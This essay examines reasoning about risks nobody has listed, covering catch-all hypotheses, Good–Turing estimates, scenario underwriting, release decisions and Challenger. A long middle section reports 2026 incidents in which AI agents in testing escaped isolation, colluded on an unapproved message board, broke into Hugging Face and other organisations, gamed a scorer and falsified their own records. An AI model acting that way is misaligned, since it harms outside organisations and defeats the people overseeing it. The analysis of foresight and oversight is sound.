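An obvious remedy is to add an item for "something not on our list", which philosophers call the catch-all hypothesis. The statisticians George Barnard, Leonard Savage and Dennis Lindley argued about it in a 1962 discussion, and a statistics blog has posted extracts. In *G.A. Barnard* (2014), Barnard objects that probabilities add up to 1 only if somebody has counted all the possibilities. In *G.A. Barnard* (2015), Savage answers that the list can be completed with "something else", which he thinks will work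 for anyone who honestly considers it improbable. In *G.A. Barnard* (2017), Lindley gives the remaining hypotheses a probability of ε, the letter mathematicians use for tiny quantities. Barnard replies, "Choice of letter has an emotional significance," and points out that ε could be anything up to 1.

In 1970 the philosopher Abner Shimony suggested including the catch-all but giving it no number. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, develop his idea with the example of a food inspector. She assumes that each dish from a careful kitchen has a 1 per cent chance of carrying salmonella, and each dish from a careless kitchen a 20 per cent chance. She tests five dishes and all are positive. A careful kitchen would produce that result with probability 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion, and a careless one with probability 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000. If she began by thinking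 the two equally likely, she should now be almost certain that the kitchen is careless.

But neither hypothesis predicted the result well, so she wonders whether her test strips were contaminated, which would have made five positives certain. Her near-certainty depended on leaving out this explanation, the best of the three. If she had given all three hypotheses equal probability from the start, the careless kitchen would now have a probability of about 0.03 per cent.

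A catch-all would have left room for that explanation, but it would not have told her how seriously to take it. Let τ be the probability she reserves for the catch-all and x the probability that the catch-all gives to the evidence E. The total probability of the evidence is then

P(E) = P(careful) × P(E | careful) + P(careless) × P(E | careless) + τx

Bayes' rule divides by this total, so she needs x to calculate any of the new probabilities. Suppose she sets τ at 1 per cent and splits the rest equally. If x is 1, the five positives raise the catch-all from 1 per cent to about 98 per cent. If x is one in a million, they lower it to about 0.006 per cent. She has no way to choose between these values of x, because "neither of my hypotheses is true" covers contaminated strips, a mislabelled packet and countless other explanations that all predict different results. Wenmackers and Romeijn conclude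 that nobody can say how probable any evidence is under a catch-all.

She can still compare the hypotheses on her list, since τ and x cancel out of the ratio between them. A careless kitchen remains about three million times as probable as a careful one. But the ratio is not enough for a decision that depends on how probable something is outright, as the decision to release a model usually does. She also cannot ignore the catch-all just because 1 per cent is small, as its jump to 98 per cent shows. Fitelson and Thomason (2008) argue in *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore* that people who reason by Bayes' rule sometimes have to take implausible alternatives into account.

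Evidence against the named causes can also raise the probability of the catch-all. Suppose the coding model's engineers give three causes 0.3 each and keep 0.1 for the catch-all. Their logs then rule out two of the causes and fit the third no better than they fit the catch-all. The third cause rises to 0.75 and the catch-all to 0.25. An investigator who only crossed off causes would have declared the third proven. According to *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem*, reasoning by elimination is unwarranted whenever there is reason to expect plausible explanations that nobody has thought of. The 0.25 is still partly a guess, because the engineers had to assume how well the catch-all fits the logs.

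### Why unawareness is hard to model

Economists have tried to describe precisely what it means not to have thought of a possibility. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) gives the example of a man who has a house built without foreseeing that city rules forbid the driveway he wants. He does not know about the rules, and it would be absurd to say he knows that he doesn't know about them.

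The usual model of knowledge starts from a list of states, each of which is a complete description of how the world might be. An event is a set of states, and for every state the model specifies which events a person knows. Let E be the event that two copies of the coding model meet, and let U(E) be the event that a particular engineer is unaware of E. Dekel and colleagues set three conditions that any reasonable account of unawareness should meet:

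- If she is unaware of E, she does not know E, and she does not know that she doesn't know it.
- She never knows that she is unaware of E in particular.
- If she is unaware of E, she is also unaware of being unaware of it.

The usual model also assumes that a person knows whatever is true in every state. Dekel and colleagues prove that with this assumption nobody can be unaware of anything. Suppose the engineer is unaware of E. She is then unaware of U(E) too, so she does not know that she doesn't know U(E). But she never knows U(E) in any state, which makes "she does not know U(E)" true in every state, and the model assumes that she knows everything of that kind. She therefore both knows it and does not know it. In symbols, with K for "knows" and ¬ for "not",

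U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(all states) = ∅

Weakening the assumption does not help much, because in the versions Dekel and colleagues try, someone who is unaware of one thing knows nothing at all. They attribute the problem to using the same list of states as both the economist's description of the world and the engineer's own. If she has never thought of two copies meeting, that event should be neither true nor false in the possibilities she considers. They sketch a model that gives her a separate, less detailed list. This avoids the contradiction, but they don't claim the model is useful for studying decisions.

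*Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) disputes how much the theorem proves. It distinguishes three notions of awareness and argues that the usual models may be inadequate for one of them but can represent the other two. The theorem limits a family of models, and an engineer can accept it without believing that her list is complete. Dekel and colleagues find it quite plausible that somebody knows there is something she is unaware of. She can't know what it is, but she can use a catch-all to express that it exists.

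### What to do with old beliefs when a new danger comes to mind

Eventually one of the engineers may think of the two copies. The team must then assign a probability to this new cause, although the probabilities of the old causes already add up to 1. The economists Karni and Vierø (2010) propose a rule for this in *Reverse Bayesianism*. When evidence rules out a possibility, Bayes' rule divides its probability among the remaining ones in proportion to what they already have. Karni and Vierø's rule does the reverse, taking probability for a new possibility from all the old ones in proportion to what they have.

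If the engineers assign the two copies a probability of 0.2, they must scale the probabilities of the old causes to 80 per cent of their previous values. The ambiguous request falls from 0.6 to 0.48 and the misread folder name from 0.4 to 0.32. The request is still one and a half times as probable as the folder name.

Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about how people choose. The most important assumption is that a discovery leaves a preference between two actions unchanged if both would have the same result in the newly discovered case. Suppose the engineers would rather spend a month on clearer request forms than on folder names. If neither project would help when two copies meet, they should still prefer the forms after someone thinks of that case.

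The rule is less convincing when the new idea changes how people interpret their old evidence. Suppose the engineers had blamed ambiguous requests for 60 per cent of such losses because so many customers complained that the model had "ignored" them. They now realise that a third of those customers were running two copies. The new cause's 0.2 should then come entirely from ambiguous requests, which leaves the two old causes equally probable at 0.4 each. A discovery can also show that something thought possible is impossible, and Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extend the theory to allow for this.

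Wenmackers and Romeijn also keep the ratios among old hypotheses, but they take the new hypothesis's probability from the catch-all. If the engineers had reserved 0.3 for the catch-all, they could give the copies 0.2, keep 0.1 in reserve and leave their other probabilities unchanged. The philosopher John Earman objected that a fixed reserve would leave later ideas with smaller and smaller shares, however good they were. Wenmackers and Romeijn think they avoid this problem because they never fix the reserve's size.

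None of this explains where the 0.2 comes from. Karni and Vierø acknowledge that their theory does not predict the probability of a new event, but they reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't supply its starting probabilities either. That is a fair defence of the theory, but a developer needs a figure before anyone has thought of the danger. Karni and Vierø (2016) later describe a decision-maker who expects to discover things she can't yet imagine and has a degree of belief that she will. She could base that belief on how often she has been surprised before.

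### Estimating how often something new turns up

While breaking German codes in the Second World War, Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good found a way to estimate the probability that the next observation will be of a kind not seen before. Good published it in 1953. The Good–Turing estimate uses only the number of observations and the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once.

Suppose the developer sorts 200 incident reports about the coding model by kind. Some kinds, such as deleted files, appear dozens of times, and 12 appear once each. By the Good–Turing estimate, the chance that the next report will be of a kind not yet seen is 12/200, or 6 per cent.

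To see why, suppose one of the 200 reports is removed at random. Twelve of the 200 are the only report of their kind, so there is a 6 per cent chance that the other 199 contain nothing like the one removed. If the reports come in no particular order, the next one is in almost the same position, so its chance of being a new kind is also about 6 per cent.

The algebra confirms this. If a kind makes up a share p of all incidents, the chance that it appears exactly once in n independent reports is np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all kinds gives N₁, the expected number of kinds seen once. Dividing by n gives

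N₁/n = Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

The right-hand side is the chance that a report describes a kind of failure absent from n − 1 others. The sum includes kinds that nobody has ever seen, yet the developer can estimate it from the reports without describing any of them. The rule of three, by contrast, gives an upper bound on the rate of one named failure.

The estimate is rough. A count of 12 could easily have been 9 or 15 by luck, which would put the estimate at 4.5 or 7.5 per cent. The result also depends on how the reports are sorted. An analyst who files "deleted a photograph" and "deleted a spreadsheet" together will find fewer kinds that appear once and get a lower figure, while one who treats every report as its own kind will get 100 per cent. The estimate also leaves out incidents that nobody notices or reports. It doesn't measure severity either, so the next new kind of incident could be a misspelt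 file name or the loss of every customer's backups.

For AI, the biggest difficulty is that the system keeps changing, while the argument works only if the next report comes from the same source as the first 200. Suppose the developer then lets the model send email. One incident in five now involves email, and at first each of those is of a kind that nobody has seen. The chance that the next report describes a new kind of incident becomes 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.06, or about 25 per cent, but the estimate from the 200 old reports is still 6 per cent. The developer could start counting again with each version, but it would have very few reports just when it has to decide how widely to release the model. Even when the model stays the same, customers find new uses for it and attackers look for failures that nobody has recorded.

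A Good–Turing estimate is therefore most useful for a stable product with many reports. For a new frontier model, a high estimate is a reason to expect more surprises, but a low one is only weak evidence that few will follow.

### Submitting imagined disasters to underwriters

A developer can also try to add harms to the list before they happen. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose doing this by combining invented disasters with insurance methods. They argue that most risk regulation starts with a fairly complete list of harms. A regulator may not know how often a new drug will damage the liver, but doctors already know what liver damage is and what it costs. Many of the harms frontier AI could cause have not happened yet, and nobody has thought of them.

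They take as their model an exercise that the American government already runs for terrorism. The government gave insurers a detailed scenario for a kind of attack that had never taken place, in which a car bomb goes off at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 o'clock on a Tuesday morning. The bomb contains 100 pounds of TNT and scatters 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium, which the wind carries about 10 kilometres to the north-east. The insurers had to estimate their losses from damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers.

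Carpenter and colleagues want an agency to write similar scenarios about AI. In one of their examples, a terrorist uses a model to design a nerve agent and spreads it in the New York subway. A separate group of underwriters would estimate how often each event might happen and how much it would cost. The agency would combine these estimates with the record of real events, publish the result and repeat the process.

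Catastrophes fall into three groups: those people have observed, those they have only imagined, and those nobody has imagined. Each new scenario moves a possibility from the third group to the second. If λ is the expected number of such events in a year and ξ is the average loss from each, the scenario adds λξ to the estimated annual loss. An event with one chance in 500 per year and a loss of $10 billion adds $20 million. An analyst who doesn't speculate might still notice some of these dangers. If she notices a share π of them, her estimate is too low by (1 − π)λξ, which is $15 million if π is a quarter.

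However, the shortfall is measured against the underwriters' estimate, not the true risk. Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors in the underwriters' loss estimates but assume these errors average out to zero. If underwriters with no claims to learn from consistently guessed ten times too high, an analyst who ignored the scenario could be closer to the truth. Carpenter and colleagues do not report a trial of the method on AI, and they say the best way to find out whether it is worthless is to try it.

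An underwriter can estimate the cost of the Atlanta bomb because the scenario specifies the street, the hour and the wind, but each of these details also makes that exact event less likely. Her estimate of frequency is useful only if it covers a class of similar attacks, and somebody has to decide how broad that class is.

The most valuable part of the proposal is that one group imagines the disasters and another judges how likely they are. Writers can be as inventive as they like, because a frightening story becomes an official forecast only after someone less attached to it has assigned it a probability, which may be close to zero. A specific scenario is also useful even if its probability is badly wrong, because it shows where somebody could intervene, for example when a terrorist first asks a model for cheap poisons.

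The method does not put a probability on dangers that nobody has imagined, which Carpenter and colleagues leave outside their model. Dark speculation turns unknown unknowns into known unknowns one at a time, but it can't show how many are left. Carpenter and colleagues warn that an analyst who has worked through many scenarios may come to underestimate the remaining dangers. They add that a misaligned AI system might prefer harmful actions that people have not described, which would make the remaining dangers worse than a random sample. They therefore suggest keeping some scenarios private.

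### Choosing without a reliable probability

Decision-makers still have to act, and theorists have proposed several rules for choosing what to do. These rules can give different answers, as a hypothetical decision about the coding model shows. The developer can release it to everyone, release it in stages or wait. The figures are gains and losses in millions of dollars, and q is the probability of a serious failure that nobody has listed.

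| Option | If no unlisted failure occurs | If one occurs | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Release to everyone | 100 | −1,000 | 100 − 1,100q |
| Release in stages | 70 | −80 | 70 − 150q |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A developer that maximises expected value assigns the catch-all a probability, q, and picks the option with the highest average payoff. Here full release is best if q is below about 3.2 per cent, a staged release is best between that and about 47 per cent, and waiting is best above that. The developer only needs to know which side of 3.2 per cent q is on. But someone who argues for 1 per cent can't refute someone who argues for 5 per cent, or the reverse, and the loss of $1 billion is also a guess, because nobody knows what the failure would be.

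Robust decision-making avoids choosing a single value. Analysts test each option against a wide range of assumptions, look for the conditions in which it fails badly, and prefer an option that does tolerably well across the range. If q could be anywhere from 0 to 20 per cent, the expected value of full release runs from a gain of $100 million to a loss of $120 million. The expected value of a staged release stays between $40 million and $70 million, although it is rarely the best choice in hindsight. Analysts can vary only the assumptions they have thought of, so the method doesn't solve the problem of the incomplete list. But it favours options that people can stop or reverse, which help with many dangers that nobody has listed.

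Engineers often use a safety margin instead. They build a bridge to carry several times the heaviest load they expect, and the extra strength protects against bad steel, faulty calculations and causes they never considered, as long as the danger is too much load for the bridge. The developer could similarly limit the coding model to one customer's files at a time. This would contain the damage from two copies fighting over a machine, even if the developer had never imagined such a fight. It would not help if the model harmed people in another way, such as by persuading them to do something foolish.

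Under a strict precautionary rule, the choice is the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the table this means waiting, however small q is. Critics find this rule the easiest to attack, because any new technology might have a catastrophic effect that nobody has imagined. If that possibility were enough to stop the coding model, it would also have stopped vaccines, railways and the telephone. No test could justify lifting the ban, because a test can rule out only dangers that somebody has described.

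The legal scholar Cass Sunstein examined this temptation in a 2023 paper on Knightian uncertainty in regulation. As Carpenter and colleagues summarise it, he argues that such uncertainty persists and can't be reduced, and that regulators must take account of it. He sees the appeal of removing the worst case, but warns that doing so may impose high costs, give up large benefits or create uncertain dangers of its own. For example, if medical AI were banned, patients could die whom a better diagnosis would have saved. Sunstein's argument mainly concerns outcomes that people can imagine but can't give a probability. It becomes stronger when nobody can describe the danger, because a ban could also have harmful effects that nobody has described.

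Defenders of precaution can reply that unimagined dangers are more serious in some technologies than in others. Any surprises from a new kind of chair will be small, local and easy to correct. A model that acts by itself on millions of machines can fail on all of them at once, and it has surprised its developers before. A regulator can judge how new a system is, how far a failure could spread and whether anyone could undo it, without being able to describe the failure. Defenders can also ask for less than a ban. Carpenter and colleagues, who want people to imagine terrible outcomes, say that a horrific scenario should not by itself lead to the most restrictive rule, and that regulators should also consider how people would respond to the disaster.

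These replies give good reasons to treat some systems more cautiously than others, but they don't determine how cautious to be. Critics of precaution face a similar difficulty. A developer that ignores the catch-all because nobody can measure it has in effect set q to zero. That value suits the developer best, but it also has no evidence behind it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the resulting problem for governments an "evidence dilemma". AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their risks takes time to collect and is hard to interpret. A government that acts early may impose rules that prove useless or harmful. If it waits for firm evidence, the harm may happen first, or the technology may spread too far to control.

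A staged release eases the dilemma because it produces evidence while the possible damage is still limited. It works best for dangers that show up early and on a small scale. A release to 1,000 customers will almost certainly expose a fault that affects one customer in a hundred, provided the customers notice and report it, but it won't reveal a danger that arises only when millions of copies of the model are running at once.

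## Which of the AI incidents of 2026 had been foreseen?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. An agent is a model that works through a many-step task by itself, using tools such as a command line. Researchers had described the underlying behaviour ten years earlier, and a few people at OpenAI had seen milder versions of it in May and June. But hardly anyone seems to have expected hundreds of agents to behave this way together. Whether people foresaw the attack therefore depends on whether the question is about its kind, scale, place or time.

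### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well a model can attack software. In each task, the agent is told about one flaw in a program and must use it to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the most its models could do. It intended each agent to work alone, without internet access.

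The agents got past both restrictions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not approved. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Around 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined in. A few refused and wrote that the attack was unethical. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

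METR concludes from the agents' written reasoning that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had also read about ExploitGym's scoring and inferred that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the flag they already had. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more weight on the search for solutions online. On either account, the agents were trying to pass without doing the task as set.

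METR's count of the messages is more reliable than its account of the attacking agents' reasons, because the count comes from a copy of the board itself and the account depends much more on what other AI agents included in their summaries. Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, which set the period they could examine and could redact their report. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of word fragments long, so they had AI agents do most of the reading. These agents made mistakes, some of which the investigators didn't catch for a while. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and METR can't rule out that they lied. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained entries that the attacking agents had falsified, though every case METR found was an obvious small test.

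Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers, afterwards listed five things she had got wrong before she began:

- She had assumed that a few agents broke out separately, or that one agent had started several helpers. She did not expect more than a thousand unconnected agents to form large teams.
- She had read that agents were "leaving notes" for each other and thought this might be a garbled description of something routine. The investigators found several working message boards.
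- She had thought the agents wanted the answers to their tasks.
- She was surprised that agents would risk failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, sometimes under pressure from other agents.
- She had never seen agents make sophisticated attempts to cover up their misbehaviour. These agents worked hard at falsifying the records of their own actions, although they were trying to fool the automatic scorer and not the people at OpenAI.

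Cotra has a good record of forecasting AI progress and already knew that the attack had happened, but she still pictured a much smaller one. She was right about the kind of event but wrong about the agents' goal.

She now considers the incident far more severe than any AI misbehaviour that developers had previously made public, and at the end of August she wrote that agents would probably be able to run secretly inside an AI company within six months. Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* is calmer, describing the attack as a failure of safeguards in a research setting that had few of them, not as a sign that AI is about to take over. OpenAI's later experiments partly support Engadget. When OpenAI tested its models on ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software that its customers get, their tendency to attack other systems could fall more than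 a hundredfold. This is reassuring about the commercial product, but it is little evidence of how the next research model will behave when somebody tests it without those protections.

### What researchers had predicted

In 2016 six researchers, including Dario Amodei, published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. One of the five problems it described was reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded when it sees no mess might switch off its camera. The researchers expected reward hacking to become more common as agents and their surroundings grew more complex. The same year, OpenAI published a real case in which an agent playing a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting the same targets, because that earned more points than finishing the race.

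These descriptions are specific enough that an evaluator could have given agents a task with a weak scorer and watched for tampering, and developers did this for years. OpenAI says it had patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it had seen. It had also foreseen that an agent might try to make unauthorized connections, which was one reason it isolated the test machines.

But a tester who relied on the 2016 paper would have watched one agent and its score, and would have had no particular reason to check whether agents on separate tasks were writing to each other, or whether trying to get a better score would lead them to another company's servers.

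### What OpenAI had already seen

OpenAI's technical report traces the behaviour back to the spring. On 8 May an agent in training, which couldn't reach files it needed for its task, tried to get onto the internet and failed. On 12 May another agent left a note asking others for a missing file, and more notes followed. By 26 May agents had reached the internet. Around that time an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw cases of forbidden internet access.

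A security tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and recognised that the agents were using an improvised message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 4 July the agents' traffic brought down an internal service. While repairing it, the security team wiped the board without understanding what it was for. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new board the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the report as showing that OpenAI missed, and failed to act on, several warning signs.

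OpenAI had programs that read its models' written reasoning and flagged suspicious passages. It used them on many training runs and on most of its staff's work with coding agents, but not on these evaluations. It says that the monitoring it had in August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. But OpenAI had tuned monitors during the investigation to catch exactly this behaviour, so the ones it had in June might have done less well.

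The table grades the attack using only what people had written, built or noticed before 8 July.

| | What people knew or expected | Grade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kind | Researchers had described score-gaming in 2016. OpenAI isolated its test machines against forbidden connections, and staff had seen a message board. | Foreseen |
| Scale | Staff who knew of the board on 27 June let the run continue. | Not foreseen |
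| Place | OpenAI isolated the evaluations but did not monitor the agents' reasoning there. | Partly foreseen |
| Time | The 2016 paper gave no date. By late May a few staff knew that agents were already reaching the internet. | Foreseen by a few, very late |

From late May at least, the message board was an unknown known for OpenAI as a whole, rather than an unknown unknown. Some employees had seen it, but the leaders of the July security response did not learn of it or its importance from them. Hugging Face had no way of knowing what was happening inside OpenAI's tests, so an attack by another company's evaluation may well have been an unknown unknown for it.

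### Other incidents, and how long they stayed hidden

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably the intruder.

Anthropic and Meta later made similar admissions, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*. Anthropic said that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, the Anadolu Agency reported. In September, The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026) reported that an OpenAI agent had accessed non-public files on the statistics website of Australia's public health insurer. The files included no patient records. Carlson's *How Cos. Using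 AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents* (2026) describes two more cases from training or evaluation, in which agents reached a research organisation's private data and altered someone else's database.

| Incident | Event and discovery | Disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Message board in OpenAI's training runs | Began 12 May; one team noticed in late May | August |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July; Hugging Face knew by 16 July, OpenAI on 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
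| Agents' attack on OpenAI's own research systems | 13–19 July; an alert on 19 July | August |
| Anthropic's models in three organisations | From April | 30 July |
| OpenAI's agent in the Medicare portal | During training or evaluation | September |

Anthropic's models had been getting into outside systems since April, but the public learned of it only at the end of July. Until then, nobody at OpenAI or Meta could use those cases to decide what to look for. METR notes that improvised message boards have also turned up in incidents involving agents from companies other than OpenAI.

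Such delays are normal. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that Manifold Security, an AI security company, found 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents did harm their operators hadn't intended. The median time from an agent's first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days, and fewer than a quarter of the disclosures fully explained the cause.

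That median depends on the date from which each delay is counted. For Hugging Face, OpenAI's delay was 10 days from the break-in on 11 July, but 70 days from the first note on 12 May. The median also leaves out incidents that companies have found but not yet announced. An August incident that takes five months to become public could not appear in a list compiled in October, so the typical delay for recent incidents is probably longer than the median.

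### Attackers with agents of their own

Several cases since October look different because the agents came from outside the company that was harmed, and in at least one case a person or group used them deliberately. On 30 October the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis said that an outsider had used "offensive agentic techniques" to get into its internal systems. The intruder saw customers' names and email addresses but, as far as the company knew, none of their investigations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chainalysis Warns Customers After “Offensive Agentic” Security Incident*. In December, The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) reported that the search company Perplexity had blocked an autonomous agent seeking its cloud credentials, and that related attacks had obtained such credentials at two other companies.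 Abdullahi (2026), in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*, describes agents that reportedly reached Anthropic's business systems through another firm's software in less than half a day.

OpenAI predicted in its August technical report that attackers would copy the behaviour of its agents and deliberately use groups of them in the near term. The report came out about nine weeks before Chainalysis announced that it had been attacked, so hindsight can't have improved the prediction. OpenAI was right about the timing. It was also right, or nearly right, about the kind of attack, since Chainalysis didn't say whether one agent or many had attacked it. But OpenAI described the targets only as organisations in all industries, which was too broad to help anyone decide where to add defences. It also expected the attacks to be more sophisticated than the one by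 its own agents, and what Chainalysis has described so far doesn't show that.

By then, several hundred agents had broken into a company by accident, so it was fairly easy to predict that somebody would try it deliberately.

### How hindsight changes the picture

Everyone who grades these incidents knows how they ended. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of an early nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas. He told some groups how it had ended, giving each a different ending, and asked everyone to judge how likely each outcome had been, ignoring any ending they had been told. People rated an outcome as more likely if they believed it had happened. The ending also affected which details of the account they judged important.

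In a related study, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union to estimate the chances of various outcomes. When the students later tried to recall their estimates, they tended to remember higher probabilities than they had given for the outcomes they thought had happened.

Hindsight's effect on details is the more troubling one here. OpenAI's investigators already knew about the Hugging Face incident when they reviewed the logs, and they picked out the events that led to it. The failed attempt of 8 May looks like the first step of an attack in their finished list, but at the time it was one stuck agent in a training program that produces failures all the time.

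An alert can precede most disasters and still be a weak sign of one. Suppose that one evaluation run in 500 ends in a serious break-out, that a certain alert goes off in 90 per cent of those runs, and that it also goes off in 5 per cent of harmless runs. When the alert sounds, the chance of a break-out is

0.002 × 0.9 / (0.002 × 0.9 + 0.998 × 0.05)

or about 3.5 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show how sensible staff could see such an alert, let the run continue, and be right 96 times out of 100. Somebody who looks only at the runs that ended badly will find the alert in nine out of ten of them and wonder how anyone could have ignored it. Even so, a 3.5 per cent chance of breaking into another company may be a good reason to stop a test, since the test can usually run again the next week.

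Some of the signs at OpenAI withstand this better than others. The notes and failed attempts of early May probably don't count for much. The alert of 27 June counts for more, because the people who responded to it understood what was happening without knowing how things would end. They identified the evaluation and the message board that same day, and saw that the agents were using an internal service to reach other parts of the network, but they lacked a reason to think it serious. The late-May sighting also counts, since an internal team made it at the time and not in August.

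Cotra's list of five errors is good evidence for a similar reason. Hindsight makes people remember their old expectations as closer to the truth than they were, so if she misremembers hers, she was probably further off than she says.

Hindsight can also make predictions look better than they were. Writers on AI risk have described so many disasters that almost anything that goes wrong will resemble one of them. If someone lists 500 dangers and one comes true, that is weak evidence of foresight. *Concrete Problems* named five, and one of them, reward hacking, has since appeared in all the leading language models, according to OpenAI. That is a much better record, though the paper predicted the kind of failure and not what happened in July 2026.

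### "Unforeseeable" as an excuse

AI developers have an interest in calling an incident unforeseeable, just as the defence contractors of the 1960s had in calling their overruns unknown unknowns. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* argues that an organisation is accountable for what its agents do, even when an agent chose the action itself. Recorded Future sells security services, so it benefits when companies worry about this, but the principle is an ordinary one that also applies to a farmer whose bull gets out through a gap in the fence.

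OpenAI did not claim that the attack was impossible to foresee. Its public post says that the incident should never have occurred and that, with hindsight, some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". The technical report, published the same day, makes almost the same statement but uses "could have", which means only that things might have gone differently, without the admission of fault in "should have".

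The technical report also calls the incident an outlier that arose from a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models, and messages from other agents that drew the models away from their goal. But OpenAI had deliberately trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate, and the impossible tasks sent agents to the board, so these events were more likely to occur together than independent accidents would have been. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one of the other 700. Since more than a fifth of the tasks might have had no solution and the model had been trained not to give up, agents were likely to look for a way round the rules.

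The excuse is stronger for the individual flaws that the agents used. Some were unknown to OpenAI and to the companies that made the software, and OpenAI could not have listed them all beforehand with any reasonable amount of care. But a developer can allow for flaws it hasn't identified by assuming that its models will find some gap in their isolation and putting a second, separate barrier behind the first. OpenAI adopted this principle for its research systems after the attack. In July it already had monitors that could have served as a further safeguard, but it had not extended them to the evaluations in which it was asking its models to break into software.

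## Why does doubt inside an organisation fail to reach those who decide?

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in a booster rocket because the rubber O-rings that sealed it did not work properly in the cold. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, it was 36°F at lift-off, and Morton Thiokol's managers had overruled the engineers under pressure from NASA. A presidential commission later found that NASA's top administrators had not known how serious the O-ring problem was. The problem was an unknown known for them, because engineers further down had written memos about it.

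The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, reports in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles. If the risk had been 1 in 100,000 per flight, the chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million.

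Feynman also collected estimates of the chance that the main engines would make a mission fail.

| Who made the estimate | Chance of failure |
| --- | --- |
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA managers | 1 in 100,000 |

Rocketdyne's engineers, who worked for the company that sold the engines, agreed more with the managers than with the engineers at Marshall, so the disagreement was not simply between engineers and managers.

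Feynman made his own estimate of the risk from faults that nobody had yet discovered. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 in the first half of that time and three in the second. He thought it reasonable to expect at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. An engine runs for about 500 seconds on a mission, so that is one surprise per 500 missions for each engine. Like the Good–Turing estimate, his method uses the record of past surprises to estimate how often new ones will occur, without predicting what they will be. His estimate was 200 times higher than the managers' figure, before he had counted the faults that engineers already knew about.

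### How the gap formed

Part of the gap came from treating a goal as an estimate. The range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights. Feynman thought that special care might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials objected that those rockets were unmanned, and that a manned vehicle's probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or ought to be.

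Managers also took too much reassurance from earlier flights. The shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss before Challenger. If the true risk was 1 in 100, as the engineers estimated, the chance of 24 safe flights was 0.99²⁴, or about 79 per cent. If it was 1 in 100,000, as the managers estimated, the chance was nearly 100 per cent. The safe flights were therefore only about 1.3 times as likely under the managers' figure as under the engineers'. The rule of three gives an upper limit of about 12 per cent for the risk per flight, well above both figures.

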